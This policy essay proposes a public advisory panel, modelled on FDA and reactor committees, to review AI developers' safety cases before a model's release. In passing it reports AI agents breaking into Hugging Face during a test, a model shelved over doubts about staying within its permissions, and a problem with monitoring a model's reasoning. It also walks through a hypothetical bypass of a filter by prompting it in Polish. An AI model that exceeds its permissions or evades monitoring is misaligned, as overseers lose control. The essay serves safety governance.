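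The order that President Trump signed on June 2 encourages but does not require developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

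Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in August and decided not to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and who had seen it. When both the test and its rules are secret, outsiders have almost nothing to challenge.

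On September 29 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate accord with Trump. Under its main terms, described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would strengthen its internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump also suggested that about ten people would watch over the arrangement. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by January 31, but they set no date for the auditors to finish.

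In October Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, revived the stronger idea by calling for an approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said on a podcast that a company can't sell a drug until it has persuaded the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI needed at least such a requirement (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

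| Proposal or arrangement in 2026 | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassett's idea, May | The federal government | The federal government |
| Executive order, June | The federal government, with early access for some infrastructure operators | Officially, only the developer |
| White House accord, September | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | The developer |
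| Hinton's idea, October | A regulator | The regulator |

As press reports describe them, none of these would give the public a safety argument to read before a release.

People who disagree about regulation have all criticized the government's role. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require public disclosure and allow court review whenever that happens. The free-market James Madison Institute fears that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing.

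A public panel would partly address this complaint. Officials could still pressure a company in private, but they would find it harder to pass off a political demand as a safety measure if the panel had just published a letter on the model's weaknesses.

### Whether anyone holds the decision open

An FDA panel meets before an official decides on an application. In most places, AI models don't need an official's approval, so it isn't obvious whom a panel would advise. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a US president would need authority from Congress to make approval compulsory, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without it.

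The best reply is that an advisory panel needs a waiting period before release more than it needs a licensing requirement. Neither the FDA's panels nor the reactor committee can block anything. California already requires a report by the day of release, and New York will from January. Making that deadline two weeks earlier would be a much smaller change than building an agency. The panel would then be advising the developer, which is a serious weakness, but its advice would at least come while it could still affect the decision.

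A legislature would also have to write its own rules on open meetings. The federal law on open committee meetings covers groups that advise the government, so a panel that advised only companies could lawfully meet in private.

Some skeptics object to the waiting period too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on the Substack site Out of Control, argues that because AI models produce speech, requiring companies to seek approval looks like censorship before publication, which the US Constitution rarely allows. The essay also questions what "proven safe" could mean for such a general tool.

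A duty to publish and wait is easier to defend than a license, because the developer may release the model whatever the panel concludes. A court might still object to the delay. The second argument is a good reason not to ask a panel to certify that a model is safe. The panel could instead judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about the model for its intended uses.

### Frequent releases and use inside the company

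OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. IT之家 reported that by early October the company had tested a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved it over doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A committee that took months to review each model would always be discussing an old one. Carpenter and Ezell point out that smaller changes, such as extra training or new software around a model, can also alter its risks, so it is hard to say when an old model has become a new one.

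The reactor committee has a partial answer, since it checks only what is new about a later copy of an approved reactor. Similarly, an AI developer could post a page or two explaining why its last safety case still covers an update, and the panel could ask for a full review if it disagreed. Small changes can add up, so every model line should probably get a full review at least once a year.

The objection about internal use is harder to answer, because models can cause harm before release. A drug that never reaches the market mostly goes unused, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for some training runs or for other work before release. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop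 new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

A public meeting two weeks before release would come too late for these risks. An earlier meeting about each unreleased model would be awkward, since the model may change every day and rivals would learn what was coming. The panel could more practically review a developer's standing safety case for internal work once or twice a year. The safety case would cover which models may run unsupervised, what they can access and who can shut them down. Evaluators inside the company could check whether staff followed it. This arrangement resembles the two-stage licensing of reactors.

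### Details that help attackers

A good safety case for a model with hacking skills might contain instructions for an effective attack. To show that its safeguards work, the developer has to describe what they stopped, and a complete description could teach someone to get past the safeguards.

A recent case shows when withholding information is justified. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

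The case for withholding the methods is strong. An attacker could use a working method immediately, while banks and governments may need months or years to replace their encryption. The public doesn't need the method to protect itself, because the companies said which newer standards are unaffected and urged everyone to switch. The companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Outside the two companies, the government had also seen the findings.

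Withholding the dates is harder to justify. No one could learn how to break a code from a date, though it might help a rival work out how capable the companies' models were at the time. With the dates, the public could judge whether "promptly" meant two days or two months.

Secrecy also caused harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the statement. People had heard that something was wrong with encryption but couldn't tell how bad it was. They now had the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat, but no way to check it.

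The statement was a security warning, not an argument for releasing a model. Suppose one of these companies later wants to release the model that found the weaknesses. The company would have to claim in its safety case that the model won't help a user exploit them. The public version could include that claim, the kind of test that supports it, how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. The panel would receive the details of the attack in a closed session, just as FDA panel members receive confidential papers they can't discuss in public.

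The developer shouldn't decide alone what to delete, because some applicants in reactor reviews have marked far too much as proprietary. An independent reviewer could approve each deletion and explain how much the conclusion depends on the deleted material. Somebody should also reconsider each deletion on a set date, which for the cryptographic findings might be when most important systems have switched. Trade secrets deserve less protection than attack methods, because a leaked trade secret mainly harms the company.

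For some models, nearly all the important information would have to stay secret. The public session would then cover side issues, and outsiders would rely almost entirely on the panel. That is still better than relying on the company alone, but it defeats most of the purpose of early publication.

### Experts, lobbyists and performers

AI has few independent experts, far fewer than the 60,000 bank examiners that Carpenter and Ezell found working for US government agencies in 2022. But the panel could be small, because it would question an argument rather than inspect an industry. The reactor committee had nine members in July, with full-time staff to help them, and only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models.

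The experts' lack of independence is a bigger problem than their number. Many of the people who understand these models best work for a developer or depend on one for access. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by December 31 will probably come from the same small group. A panel could give some seats to statisticians, security engineers, aviation investigators and others who know how safety arguments fail in other fields. They would need help with the technical details, but an outsider might have noticed that OpenAI gave two different figures for what seems to be the same test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

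Companies and campaigners would try to influence such a panel. At the FDA, patient and consumer representatives often had undisclosed ties to groups with drug company funding, and several critics of MDMA therapy hadn't disclosed their links to an activist group. In AI, a rival could also file objections just to slow a launch, and an administration feuding with a company could appoint the company's enemies to the panel. It would help to give members fixed terms, split appointments between several bodies, and require both members and speakers to disclose their funding. Outside interests would also have less reason to capture a panel without a veto, but developers could ignore it more easily.

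An advisory committee's meetings could also become a performance. Members might ask tough questions to look good in public, the developer's engineers would give rehearsed answers, and the developer would release the model on the planned date anyway. Research on committees suggests some of this would happen, because people tend to protect their reputations when they know others are judging them.

A written letter encourages less grandstanding than a day of speeches, particularly if its recommendations are numbered and the developer must respond to each one. People could also check later whether the reviews had any effect. If the first ten led to no change in a model, its safeguards or its release plan, the panel would be hard to defend. Changes a developer made after the reviewer's first questions should count, because a company that expects a public meeting may fix its worst problems beforehand.

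### A worked design

Under one possible design, a developer posts a redacted safety case and an independent reviewer's assessment at least ten business days before release. A panel then meets in public, with a closed session for dangerous details, and issues a letter that the developer must answer in writing.

Suppose a company wants to release a model on March 15, 2027. The reviewer, whom the panel's office chooses from an approved list and the company pays through that office, starts work by early February and has access to the model without its safeguards. The public part would run like this:

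| Date in 2027 (invented) | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | Company posts the safety case, the reviewer's assessment and a list of deletions with reasons |
| Monday, March 8 | Deadline for written comments and for registering to speak |
| Tuesday, March 9 | Panel meets in public, then in closed session, and afterwards summarizes in public what the closed session covered |
| Thursday, March 11 | Panel publishes its letter |
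| Monday, March 15 | Company publishes its answer and, at the earliest, releases the model |

The company claims that the model won't help an ordinary user break into a power company's network. In support, it says that the model refuses nearly all such requests, a separate filter catches most of the rest, and staff close suspicious accounts within an hour. The reviewer agrees about the refusals but notes that the company tested the filter only in English.

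A security engineer in Warsaw reads this on March 2. She can't use the new model, but the company's current one has the same filter, so she tests that one in Polish and gets several forbidden answers. She sends her results to the panel on March 4. In the public session, a member asks the company's engineers about other languages, and they have no figures. In its letter, the panel recommends testing the filter in the twenty languages that customers use most.

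The company can then postpone the release to run the tests, release the model in English first, or refuse and explain why. If it promises to run the tests later, somebody has to check that it does. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

Under this timetable, outsiders get a week with the papers before comments close, whereas the public comment deadlines for Moderna's and Capricor's panels fell before the papers came out. A week is still short for original research, but the engineer didn't need long because she could experiment on a similar product already on sale. In this respect, the procedure might work better for AI than for drugs.

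### What it would cost in delay

If the documents are ready on the day the company would otherwise release the model, the design delays the release by ten business days, or two weeks. For a company that releases a major model every thirteen weeks, customers would be waiting for a finished model about 15% of the time. The panel can't shorten the delay much without giving up the week for comments.

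The actual delay would often be shorter. The June order already encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, and the public steps could happen during that time. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days. A developer could also let its preview partners keep using the model during the review, and security teams could use it to repair their own systems. Urgent fixes that make a released model safer should be exempt.

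If OpenAI had posted the full system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 1, 2026, along with its summary of the safety argument, the earliest release under this design would have been September 16, thirteen days after the actual release. Outsiders would have learned about the problem with monitoring Astra's reasoning while OpenAI could still change the release. Senator Blumenthal's letter and the first corrections to the card would also have come before the decision, but the corrected health scores would have come after it.

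Competition with China is the usual argument against any delay. It was the loudest public objection to the draft of the June order, according to Lawfare, and RANE warned that restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory. An American panel wouldn't slow those developers down. A source told Axios that the voluntary framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about. The delay would therefore fall on American companies. A two-week delay would matter a great deal if a Chinese rival were two weeks behind, but it is unlikely to decide much if the gap is several months.

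The longer delay comes when the panel finds a problem, since fixing a bad safeguard might take a month. But the panel exists to cause that kind of delay, so the delay should count as a drawback only when the panel's objection turns out to be wrong.

### What would trigger a review

A threshold based on computing power, like the one in New York's law, is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. It could cover a harmless large model and miss a smaller one that someone has trained to hack. The government's classified test measures danger more directly, at least for hacking, but outsiders can't tell whether officials have applied it properly. A developer's own risk rating draws on detailed knowledge, but the developer can avoid a review by choosing a lower rating.

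A combination would probably work best. The computing threshold could decide which developers and models fall under the rule at all. Within that group, any of the following would require a full review:

- the model is clearly more capable than the developer's last reviewed model in hacking, biology or evading human control;
- the developer plans to weaken or remove a safeguard that the last safety case relied on;
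- the developer plans to release the weights, so that nobody can take the model back.

The independent reviewer, not the developer, would decide whether a change met one of these tests. Other changes would need only the short notice. The third test deserves the strictest treatment, and perhaps a longer comment period, because an objection raised after an open-weight model is released is nearly useless.

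### If the developer still decides

This design does reasonably well on three of the four conditions for an argument to be open to challenge. Outsiders can see most of the argument, apart from the deletions. They have some time and usually an earlier model to experiment on, but not the raw records. They can reach the company through the docket and the public meeting.

The fourth condition is that the decider is still uncommitted and is expected to answer the panel. A rule can require an answer, but no rule can make the developer uncommitted if it remains the sole decider. By March 1 the invented company has spent heavily on its model, briefed its customers and perhaps promised investors a spring launch. The people who wrote the safety case may well also answer the panel's letter, and the experiments on accountability suggest that they will mostly look for reasons they were right.

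Developers sometimes change their minds late, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But that decision followed the company's own tests, and companies find it easier to believe bad news from their own staff than from outsiders.

A company could reduce the problem by not announcing a release date until it has answered the panel's letter. It could also give the final decision to directors who had no part in building the model. The September accord already requires board committees to read audit reports, and they could read the letter as well. But directors have a duty to the company, and its revenue depends on releasing models.

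The only complete remedy is to let someone other than the developer keep the decision open. Without being a full licensing agency, a regulator could have the power to extend the waiting period once, for instance by 30 days, if the panel identified a serious flaw in its letter and the developer's answer didn't deal with it. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and the developer could challenge them in court. Conner's proposal for Congress would require much the same for any government restriction on a model. A judge reviewing the extension could compare the published safety case, the panel's letter and the developer's answer, which is far more than anyone had when the Commerce Department took Mythos and Fable away from the public in June.
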